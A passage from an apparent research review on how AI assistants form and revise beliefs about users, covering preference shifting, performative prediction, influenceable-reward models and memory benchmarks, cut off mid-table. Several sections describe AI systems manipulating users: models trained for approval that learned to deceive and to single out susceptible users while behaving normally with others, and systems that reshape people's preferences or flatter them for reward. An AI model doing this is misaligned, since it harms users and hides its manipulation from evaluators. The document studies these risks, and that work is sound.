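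The paper also tests several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user took the claim back in conversation, the rate of later failures on the same subject fell by less than three percentage points. Asking the agent to correct its notes cut the rate by about six points, and telling it to treat every note as unverified cut it by more than eight. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced the overall failure rate in Hermes-Agent from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs without a saved note.

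With that instruction, the agent still saved the claim in 14.2% of runs, down from 22.8%, so the instruction can't have worked only by preventing notes. At the failure rates Mao and colleagues report for this model, that drop would account for only about two of the six points. The remaining notes were less likely to overstate the claim, which may explain some of the rest.

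## Wrong beliefs that change the person until they fit

Suppose the travel assistant wrongly guesses that its principal prefers cheap trips, and for a year it suggests slow, cheap trains. The principal accepts most of them. They may still prefer fast trips and not bother to object, so the assistant is double counting its own guess. Or they may have started reading on the train, got used to the slower pace and come to prefer it. The bookings look the same either way, but in the second case the assistant's belief has become correct.

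The assistant can tell these cases apart by watching what the principal books without a suggestion. At the usual 80% reliability, each unprompted cheap booking multiplies the odds of a real change by four.

If the preference has changed to fit the belief, though, nothing in the principal's current behavior reveals the original mistake. A cumulative sum test, a measure of fit and a direct question all compare the belief with what the principal wants now, and the two match. Evidence of the mistake has to come from elsewhere, such as bookings from before the assistant arrived or the habits of similar travelers who never used it. Even that leaves some doubt about whether the assistant caused the change, because the principal might have changed anyway, for example after moving to a job with shorter hours.

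### Preferences that form when someone asks

Sometimes a person has no earlier preference for the agent to get wrong. Many psychologists hold that people often form a preference when asked, rather than recalling one. They call this preference construction.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) reports a study in which 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference immediately or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 needed help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

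Saracay and colleagues conclude that agents should help people form preferences instead of only asking about them. But an agent that picks the examples also influences which preferences people form. In their formal model, each user has a target item from the start, and the right example or explanation makes the user aware of what they want. The model therefore can't represent an agent whose choice of examples leads the user to want something else.

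### Ratings that move toward a displayed prediction

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether a recommender's prediction changes how much people say they like something (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, 2011). In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a message that a recommender system predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5, numbers the researchers had made up.

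| How the prediction appeared | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. The gap between ratings after high and low predictions was statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the third, so people gave less weight to a system they had reason to doubt.

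In the second experiment, with 197 people, the researchers raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions by 1.5 points. The 3-point difference between raised and lowered predictions moved ratings by about half a point. In the third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. Each point of shift moved ratings by 0.35 points on average, though the effect varied widely between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction.

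The prediction had the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. If it had changed how much they enjoyed watching, it should have had a larger effect when shown beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the prediction probably influences people while they are deciding on their answer. Their 2013 article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, describes it as an anchor for a preference that people construct. However, the experiments measured each rating only once, so they are better evidence that the prediction changes what people report than that it changes what they want.

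Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is, because developers usually judge accuracy by comparing predictions with the ratings people give afterwards.

### Choices that people didn't make

Experiments on choice blindness come closer to changing what people like. In the original study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

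*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports a later study in which participants rated the faces and chose again. They gave higher ratings to the rejected faces they had been given as their own choice, and became more likely to choose them in the second round.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) replicated the basic effect with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17% of the swaps. The same day, participants rated every face separately. For the 25 who also took part in a follow-up about 16 days later, the table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher they rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected.

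| What happened after the choice | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The participant explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| The participant explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap weakened people's preference for the face they had really chosen but, on average, didn't reverse it. A follow-up two weeks later found no sign of an effect, though with 25 people it could have missed a small remaining shift. This is a limit on how long the effect lasts rather than a failed replication. Experiments on political attitudes have found more lasting changes, especially when people also argued for the opinion they had supposedly given.

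Older experiments on how choosing affects liking are harder to interpret. In the classic design, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rises. But ratings are noisy, and the choice is further evidence of which item the person already liked more. The second ratings of the two items would therefore tend to move apart even if the person's preferences hadn't changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* reviews this flaw and points out that it disappears if the choice doesn't reflect the person's preference.

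*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people thought they were choosing among options that were flashed too briefly to see. They came to like the "chosen" options more, but only if they believed that they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. If this carries over to assistants, a suggestion that the principal accepts and remembers as their own idea may change their taste more than one they remember as the assistant's.

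### Choice blindness in feedback for training AI

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

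Many of these preferences were probably weak to begin with, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some also noticed more than they said, as 40% showed some form of awareness of the swaps. The experiment shows that people will defend a judgment they didn't make, but it doesn't show that they came to hold it, because the swap came after they had chosen and they never chose again.

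Wu also tested how such errors would affect training by flipping some of the labels given to reward models, which learn to score responses from human comparisons. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that would be hard to notice in a routine check. Flipping 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for another halved the average difference in score between better and worse responses. These flips were random or chosen by difficulty. Errors caused by the assistant's own suggestions would also be biased in the same direction.

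### Predictions that make themselves accurate

A prediction that affects what it predicts can settle into a stable state. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of such cases, which they called performative prediction. Let D(m) be the distribution of data that arises when a system uses the model m. The theory distinguishes two kinds of model:

- **A stable model** has the lowest error, of all the models available, on the data that it produces itself: m* minimizes the average error of m on D(m*).
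- **An optimal model** has the lowest error when each model is judged on its own data: it minimizes the average error of m on D(m).

Suppose a principal books fast trips 60% of the time when they hear no prediction. If the assistant announces that they like cheap trips, they book cheap ones 90% of the time, and if it announces that they like fast trips, they book fast ones 70% of the time. Both predictions are stable, because each leads to data that supports it. The optimal prediction is "cheap", because it is wrong only 10% of the time, even though it changes the principal's behavior most and they lean toward fast trips when left alone.

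Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the newest data converges to a single stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. When the model predicts a single number and is trained on squared error, it is enough for the average outcome to move by less than one point for each one-point change in the prediction.

The anchoring effect in the joke experiment is well below that limit, so it can slow the correction of a mistake but can't preserve it. Suppose a recommender overrates someone's taste for a kind of joke by one point, and seeing that prediction raises their rating by 0.35 points. If the recommender adopts each new rating as its next prediction, its error falls to 0.35, then 0.12, then 0.04.

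The outcome is different if the person's taste moves too. Suppose each joke also moves their real taste a tenth of the way toward the displayed prediction (an assumed figure, which the experiments didn't measure). Let g be the initial gap between prediction and taste. After one joke, the taste has moved by 0.1g and the remaining gap is 0.9g, so the person's rating is 0.35 × 0.9g = 0.315g above their taste. If the recommender adopts this rating as its new prediction, the new gap is 0.315g. As this repeats, the gap shrinks toward zero and the taste moves by a total of 0.1g ÷ (1 − 0.315) ≈ 0.15g, so the recommender ends up with an accurate prediction of a taste it has permanently changed.

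| How the recommender responds to each rating | How far the person's taste moves | How far the prediction moves |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts it fully | 0.15 points | 0.85 points |
| Moves a tenth of the way toward it | 0.63 points | 0.37 points |
| Ignores it | 1 point | 0 |

All three recommenders end with no error. The more slowly a system revises its belief, the more the person adjusts to fit it. An agent that is overconfident about a malleable preference is therefore more likely to end up correct by changing the person.

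### Whether it was an error

The assistant made a factual error when it first guessed that the principal preferred cheap trips, but whether it served the principal badly depends on whose preferences count.

Judged by the earlier preferences, the principal spent months on trips they didn't want and then stopped wanting anything better. But this standard also counts against changes that people are later glad of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user with unhealthy patterns of thought. If it served those preferences, it would encourage the patterns and might stop the user from ever questioning them.

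The outcome is good by the person's later preferences, but that standard would let an agent justify any influence by making it thorough enough. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

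Many philosophers appeal instead to what people would endorse on reflection. Richard Brandt, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, described an ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Nobody fully meets that description. The person reflecting has also already changed, and may approve of the change only because of it.

A different approach is to look at how the change came about. If the principal tried both kinds of train and liked the slow one better, few people would object. If the assistant hid the fast trains or exaggerated their delays, the resulting preference is suspect even if the principal is happy with it. This standard avoids choosing between the earlier and later person, but it needs an account of which influences are legitimate, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. It also requires a record of what the assistant did, because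 the final preference looks the same in both cases.

### A formal model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues set out a model in which these answers lead to different behavior. Reinforcement learning usually represents a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has a separate reward function, R_θ, for each version θ of the person, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the state. θ covers anything that affects the person's evaluation, including beliefs and moods.

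In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob values doing nothing at 10 per step and conspiracy theories at −100. Influenced Bob values doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals over five steps are:

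| Who evaluates the five steps | System does nothing | System always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 50 | −500 |
| Influenced Bob | −500 | 500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step will influence him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, influencing him brings a total of −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Carroll and colleagues prove that a permanent change in the person becomes worthwhile over a long enough planning horizon if the average satisfaction available after the change exceeds the best available without it.

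Planning less far ahead isn't a general solution, because some influence is rewarded immediately. For example, clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize. The table applies them to Bob and to Derek, a character they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then be unhappy and wish he weren't one.

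| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Natural Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
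| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

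A system that optimizes for a person's initial reward can still have an incentive to change them. Satisfying Derek's first ambition, for example, requires turning him into someone who regrets it. Such a system can also trap people in the preferences they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and asking him again later won't help because he will give the same answer.

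Only two notions leave both men alone without depending on the designers' choice, but they can also rule out influence that a person would later welcome. Under ParetoUD, a system may act only if every version of the person does at least as well as if the system did nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one where no alternative would benefit one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the condition. The same is true for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer therefore couldn't nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had more energy.

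Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob. No rule based only on the numbers can separate the two cases, so a designer has to add information about the kind of influence. This is the strongest reason in the paper for judging a change by how it came about.

### Learning that the agent can't influence

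In 2020 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues stated two conditions that would prevent an agent from steering what it learns about its goal:

- **Unriggable:** the goal that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever it does.
- **Uninfluenceable:** the goal depends on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change, and the agent learns it by ordinary Bayesian inference about those facts.

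An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because under Bayes' rule the average posterior equals the prior. Suppose an assistant thinks its principal is equally likely to prefer cheap or fast trips. A neutral question would get a truthful answer, so the assistant would end up certain of "cheap" half the time. If it instead asks, "You'd like the cheap one, wouldn't you?", everyone who prefers cheap trips says yes, and so do 40% of those who prefer fast ones, for a total of 70% of principals. An assistant that takes the answers at face value can therefore raise its expected belief in "cheap" from 50% to 70% by asking the leading question.

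If the assistant scores 10 points for satisfying a principal who wants a cheap trip and 6 for satisfying one who wants a fast trip, asking the leading question raises its expected score from 8 to 8.8. The assistant would even give up something of value to ask it, although the answer makes nobody's trip better.

The agent can fix this by allowing for the leading question. The chance of "cheap" is then 50 ÷ 70 = 71% after a yes and 0% after a no, and the average is again 50%.

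That correction isn't enough if the question changes what people want. Suppose the 40% actually come to prefer cheap trips, and the assistant's goal is to satisfy whatever preference the principal ends up with. Even with perfect inference, it still raises the average from 50% to 70%. To make the learning uninfluenceable, the designers have to define the goal by something the assistant can't influence, such as what the principal preferred before meeting it or how the principal would have answered a neutral question.

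This removes the assistant's reason to tamper with the answer, but the designers again have to decide whose preferences count. If they choose the earlier ones, they face Derek's problem. An assistant with a fixed goal may also change people as a side effect of pursuing it.

### Accidental and rewarded influence

Carroll and colleagues count both side effects and deliberate steering as influence. They say a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of pursuing it has this result. Other researchers use "incentive" only for cases where controlling the person's preferences would itself help the system score higher.

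The recommender that retrained on joke ratings changed people's tastes by accident. Its errors could go in either direction, and its training didn't reward changing anyone's taste. But training a system to maximize satisfaction over many interactions reinforces any influence that makes people easier to satisfy. Better predictions reduce accidental influence but can make rewarded influence more effective.

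Current training methods use some of these rewards. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement come closest to the real-time notion in the table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final-reward notion, since people judge a response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues see flattery by chatbots as one sign of this. Wu cites a 2026 result that such training can amplify sycophancy if the people comparing responses are biased toward agreement.

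The most direct evidence comes from 2024 experiments in which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to maximize approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how much a real person's wishes would change.

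## How well language model assistants revise their picture of a user

Most of the agents in the preceding sections revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule or something close to it. A language model learns to predict text, so it won't necessarily do the same. Researchers test this by giving models a user's past choices, conversations or stored notes and checking whether the replies fit what the user wants now.

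### Learning from repeated choices

In *Bayesian Teaching*, Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models on the same five rounds of flight booking as the exact Bayesian program. Each round offers three flights, so random guesses are right a third of the time. People also played the assistant for 48 of the 624 simulated users.

| Assistant | Right after one round | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
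| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models barely improved after the first round. Giving them 30 rounds instead of five made no meaningful difference, and neither did telling them to reason step by step. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

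The same models started out much better when 500 real people chose the flights, but they still didn't improve as they saw more choices. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, and many people do. So a user with common tastes can get good recommendations from a model that has learned almost nothing about them.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on the flight task. Some copies learned to imitate an assistant that always names the flight the user wanted, and others learned to imitate the exact Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds. The training covered only flights, so the last two columns show how well the skill carries over to other tasks.

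| Training | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| On the true answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| On the Bayesian program's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian program's guesses, even wrong ones, than from right answers, because the guesses always follow from the user's choices so far. In the early rounds, the right answer depends partly on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so a model can't learn to work it out from what it has seen.

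In an October 2026 follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how often the Gemma model gives the same answer as the Bayesian program, whether or not that answer is what the user wanted. The two agreed 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after training on the true answers. Without training, they agreed at about chance level. Making one of the user's choices random had no significant effect on either trained model, but making three random did.

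Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference either. This is correct for the flight task, because the simulated user's preference never changes. But if a user's preferences can change, five cheap bookings followed by five fast ones should lead to a different belief than the same ten in random order. Neither study included such a user. A model could therefore pass these tests and still be slow to update when a user's preferences change. Training on users who never change might even teach it to ignore the order of events.

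### Early guesses that models don't abandon

A model can also go wrong within a single conversation by guessing what the user wants before the user has finished explaining. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. If a model answers before the message about melting, it will get three hours, but the correct answer is five.

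The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. Scores were 39% lower on average when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they scored 95% as high as with the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

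Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on it after the user supplied the real details. Their clearest evidence comes from a test in which the user restates all the details in a final message. The table shows two models' average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
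|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, the user's last message contains all the pieces. The only difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's failed attempts, which lowers GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by 18.

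This is early commitment rather than staleness, because the simulated user wants the same thing throughout and the model's guess was never correct. It also resembles double counting. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, and that a model can later mistake these for things the user asked for. The study's two reasoning models wrote replies 33% longer on average than the other models did, and performed no better.

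The models mainly became less consistent. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. One would expect this if the outcome depends on which guess the model happens to make first. Minimizing randomness in the models' word choice didn't solve the problem.

Real users may reveal more than one detail per message, but the two models tested on instructions split into only two messages were still less reliable. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be larger or smaller in current models.

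### Preferences that change after a life event

The simulated users in those two experiments never changed their minds. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test what happens when users do. In one example, a user likes to discuss questions in the Socratic style. The user then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never states this new preference. Later, the user asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model has to choose the most suitable of five replies, one of which follows the old preference.

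The November 2026 version has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has about six months of conversation history, roughly as long as a 400-page book. The user's preference has changed in 59% of the questions. In the simulation, each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a figure that Li and colleagues based on their survey of real people.

They tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and the average was 26.3%. Two measures are meant to isolate the failure to update:

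- **Outdated answers:** when a model was wrong about a changed preference, it chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average (95% confidence interval: 26.9% to 31.4%). If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, this would be 25%.
- **Changed against unchanged preferences:** accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences (95% confidence interval: 1.1 to 4.2 points).

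Both differences are modest. The models were wrong on about 75% of the questions about changed preferences, so an excess of 4.2% of errors comes to about three questions in a hundred. Three language models wrote the histories, and almost all of the excess is in the questions from OpenAI's o3, which make up less than a quarter of the total. Outdated replies made up 38.2% of errors on those questions, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on the questions from the other two. All 25 models tested showed both patterns, but they answered the same questions, so this is weaker confirmation than 25 independent tests would be.

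Ten of the models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five language models without the history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from general knowledge of what people like. If the five models had guessed randomly and independently, about 33% of the candidates would have remained (0.8⁵). Only 9.4% did, so the models must often have found the right reply without knowing anything about the user.

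In the remaining questions, therefore, the reply that looks best to a stranger is usually wrong. A model that can't work out the user's preference and picks the best-looking reply instead will do worse than one that picks at random. When Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an assistant would misjudge a real user.

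The models also did badly on preferences that hadn't changed, with an average score of 27.9% and a best score of 54.8%. If a model never worked out that the user liked Socratic discussion, for example, it has no belief that could become stale. The models were wrong about 72% of the time when nothing had changed and 75% of the time when something had, so the change probably didn't cause most of their errors on changed preferences.

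The failure to update was clearer in a version with shorter histories, where the user had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower on changed preferences, and outdated replies made up 47.7% of errors. One possible reason is that a recent preference is easier to find, so the assistant is more likely to keep using it. Other variations are harder to interpret. For the histories written by o3, rewriting the conversations to make users' preferences more explicit raised the share of outdated replies from 38.2% to 49.7%, but making them less explicit raised it further, to 58.8%. Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for each result.

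### Where the newest models fail

A model might choose the outdated reply because it can't find the relevant conversations among thousands of messages, or because it finds them and doesn't draw the right conclusion. Li and colleagues tested this with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. In one condition, they kept only the conversations about the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. In another, they also added one sentence in which the user states the change.

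| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon, and a paraphrase that avoided naming the new preference worked about as well. Both models therefore had trouble inferring the change, even when given all the evidence.

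This test is better evidence of staleness than the results for the 25 models. Given only the relevant conversations, Astra chose the outdated reply on 76 of the 200 questions (52% of its errors) and Argon on 47 (56%). Once the user stated the change, 33 of Astra's 76 outdated answers became correct, as did 27 of Argon's 47. The shortened histories probably exaggerate the models' tendency to choose the outdated reply, though, because they contain little evidence for the other wrong replies.

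Even when the user had stated the change, Astra was wrong about half the time. Some of those errors may come from misreading the replies. When the two models were shown a single reply and asked which preference it reflected, they were right about 82% of the time.

Some of the intended answers are also debatable, since a new chief executive might not prefer direct frameworks. For 60 of the questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, and asked them to pick the new preference from the five options. The majority picked the intended one 86.7% of the time, well above either model's score. But the people had an easier task, because they chose between short descriptions of preferences instead of full replies.

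### Recognizing an outdated fact and acting on it

A model that can identify a fact as out of date may still act as if it were true. *STALE*, which Chao and colleagues published in May 2026, tests this with 400 implicit conflicts, in which a new message makes an old belief invalid without anyone saying so. Each conflict comes with three separate questions, which test what the paper calls state resolution, premise resistance and implicit policy adaptation. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary language models Chao and colleagues tested, using their example of the cyclist with a broken leg.

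| Probe | Example | Both messages concern the same attribute | The change affects a different attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Question that presupposes the old fact | Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

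Its average over all six was 55.2%. Most other models did far worse. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% and Qwen3.5-27B 31.3%. Qwen's accuracy on same-attribute conflicts fell from 76% on direct questions to 4% on questions that presupposed the old fact.

The fall from 92% to 30% shows that Gemini can usually tell that the fact is outdated when asked directly, but often doesn't check when the question assumes the fact is still true. Part of this may be reasonable, because a statement that the user rides every day is some evidence that the leg has healed, and an agent following Bayes' rule would give it some weight. The best reply would mention the injury and ask whether it has healed. A model that writes the maintenance plan without asking treats the question's assumption as settled.

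Ordinary requests are a fairer test because they don't mention the old fact. Gemini scored 21 points lower on them than on direct questions about the same attribute, and 14 points lower when the change affected a different attribute. These requests are also the most common in practice, so asking a model directly what it believes about a user will tend to overstate how well it will act on that belief. Similarly, in the flight task, Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from the ratings. This generally gave better recommendations than the models' own.

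The results on *STALE* are direct evidence of staleness, because the old fact was correct at first and the history contains enough to show that it no longer is.

### Old and new notes side by side

Assistants that serve someone for months usually rely on a memory system, a program that extracts notes from conversations and looks up the relevant ones when a new request arrives. This lets the assistant replace an old note as soon as a new fact comes in. Chao and colleagues examined how well one such system, LightMem, does this. GPT-4o mini scored 17.8% on *STALE* with LightMem and 8.7% without a memory system.

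When new evidence arrived, LightMem looked up the three most closely related notes. These included the outdated note in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes as needing an update. It therefore detected the conflict in about 2% of all cases. Otherwise, both the old and new notes stayed in memory.

For direct questions, LightMem later retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases. Even with the new evidence available, it failed on 56.1% of direct questions and 99% of questions that presupposed the old fact. The system had usually stored and found the new evidence but had not determined which note was current.

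Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found the same difficulty with preferences that users had revised, reversed or replaced. The memory system A-Mem, with the small model Qwen3-8B, retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases but answered correctly in only 24% of those. Another system, Mem0, was right 53% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both. The two sets of cases may not be equally difficult, but the gap suggests that retrieving the old preference alongside the new one can make answers less accurate.

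DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a more capable model, did much better when it could read the whole conversation, answering 77.7% of these questions correctly and following the outdated preference in 16.3%. With each of seven memory systems, it followed the outdated preference more often, in 22% to 49% of cases. Some of the systems helped Qwen3-8B slightly, which followed the outdated preference 56% of the time when it read the whole conversation.

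Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy on these questions in every setup that Xiang and colleagues tried. They conclude that this follow-up reinforces answers based on misleading or outdated memories. The model may also have given up correct answers because it treated the follow-up as a sign of disapproval.

Searching by similarity can also miss the life event that changed a preference. A conversation about a promotion doesn't mention discussion styles, so a search for the user's preferred style is unlikely to find it. On HorizonBench, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 52.1% of changed preferences with the full history and 42.2% with the search results alone.

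Having the models write their own notes didn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to take notes on the relevant conversations and record any changed preferences. When the models answered from these notes, Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. If a model doesn't infer a change while writing its notes, the notes may omit the evidence it needs to infer the change later.

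*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that order deliveries, book restaurants and arrange travel for 56 simulated users whose preferences change between tasks. With access to the full history, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks on average and 33.7% in all four attempts. With a memory system instead, its average fell to 45.4% or lower. Even when given each user's true preferences, the best family of models averaged only 52.7%. Many of the failures therefore come from not applying a preference the agent knows, which better updating wouldn't fix.

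Scores on *VitaBench 2.0* also tended to fall from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early mistakes in memory that carry over to later tasks. But the histories also grow longer, and scores fell even when the models could read all of the history, so the decline doesn't show how much the early mistakes lower scores.

### Whether any of these tests shows a feedback loop

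Most of these tests can't show a feedback loop, because the evidence about the user doesn't depend on what the model does. HorizonBench, *STALE* and *MemSyco-Bench* use existing conversations. In the flight task, the simulated user reveals the preferred flight whatever the model recommends. *VitaBench 2.0* lets agents talk with a simulated user during each task, but the researchers constructed the histories that reveal the user's preferences.

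The experiment by Laban and colleagues comes closer to testing self-reinforcing error, because the model reads its early answer before its next reply and a wrong guess can make it more likely to repeat the mistake. But the simulated user supplies all the missing details and never accepts a wrong answer out of politeness or haste, so only the model's own words can reinforce the error. A real person might settle for a draft that is nearly right, and their replies could then reinforce the error too.

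To test directly whether an assistant's behavior keeps its mistakes in place, researchers could give two copies of the assistant the same simulated user, but start one with a false belief about that user. The user would respond only to what each copy offers or asks. If the copies still disagreed after many interactions, and the mistaken one corrected its belief once it received the other's evidence, its own behavior would have been sustaining the mistake.

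The clearest sign of self-reinforcing error in a language model assistant comes from Liang and colleagues' household tasks, where an agent relied on confident but outdated notes and so didn't ask the questions that could have corrected them. The same agent improved in the shopping tasks, so the problem isn't inevitable, even for this kind of agent.

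## Ways for an agent to reopen a settled belief

A well-chosen question could have corrected the outdated notes in the household tasks. But asking does little good if the assistant keeps using the old note alongside the new answer, or words the question so that people just agree. These faults need different remedies, and each remedy has drawbacks.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
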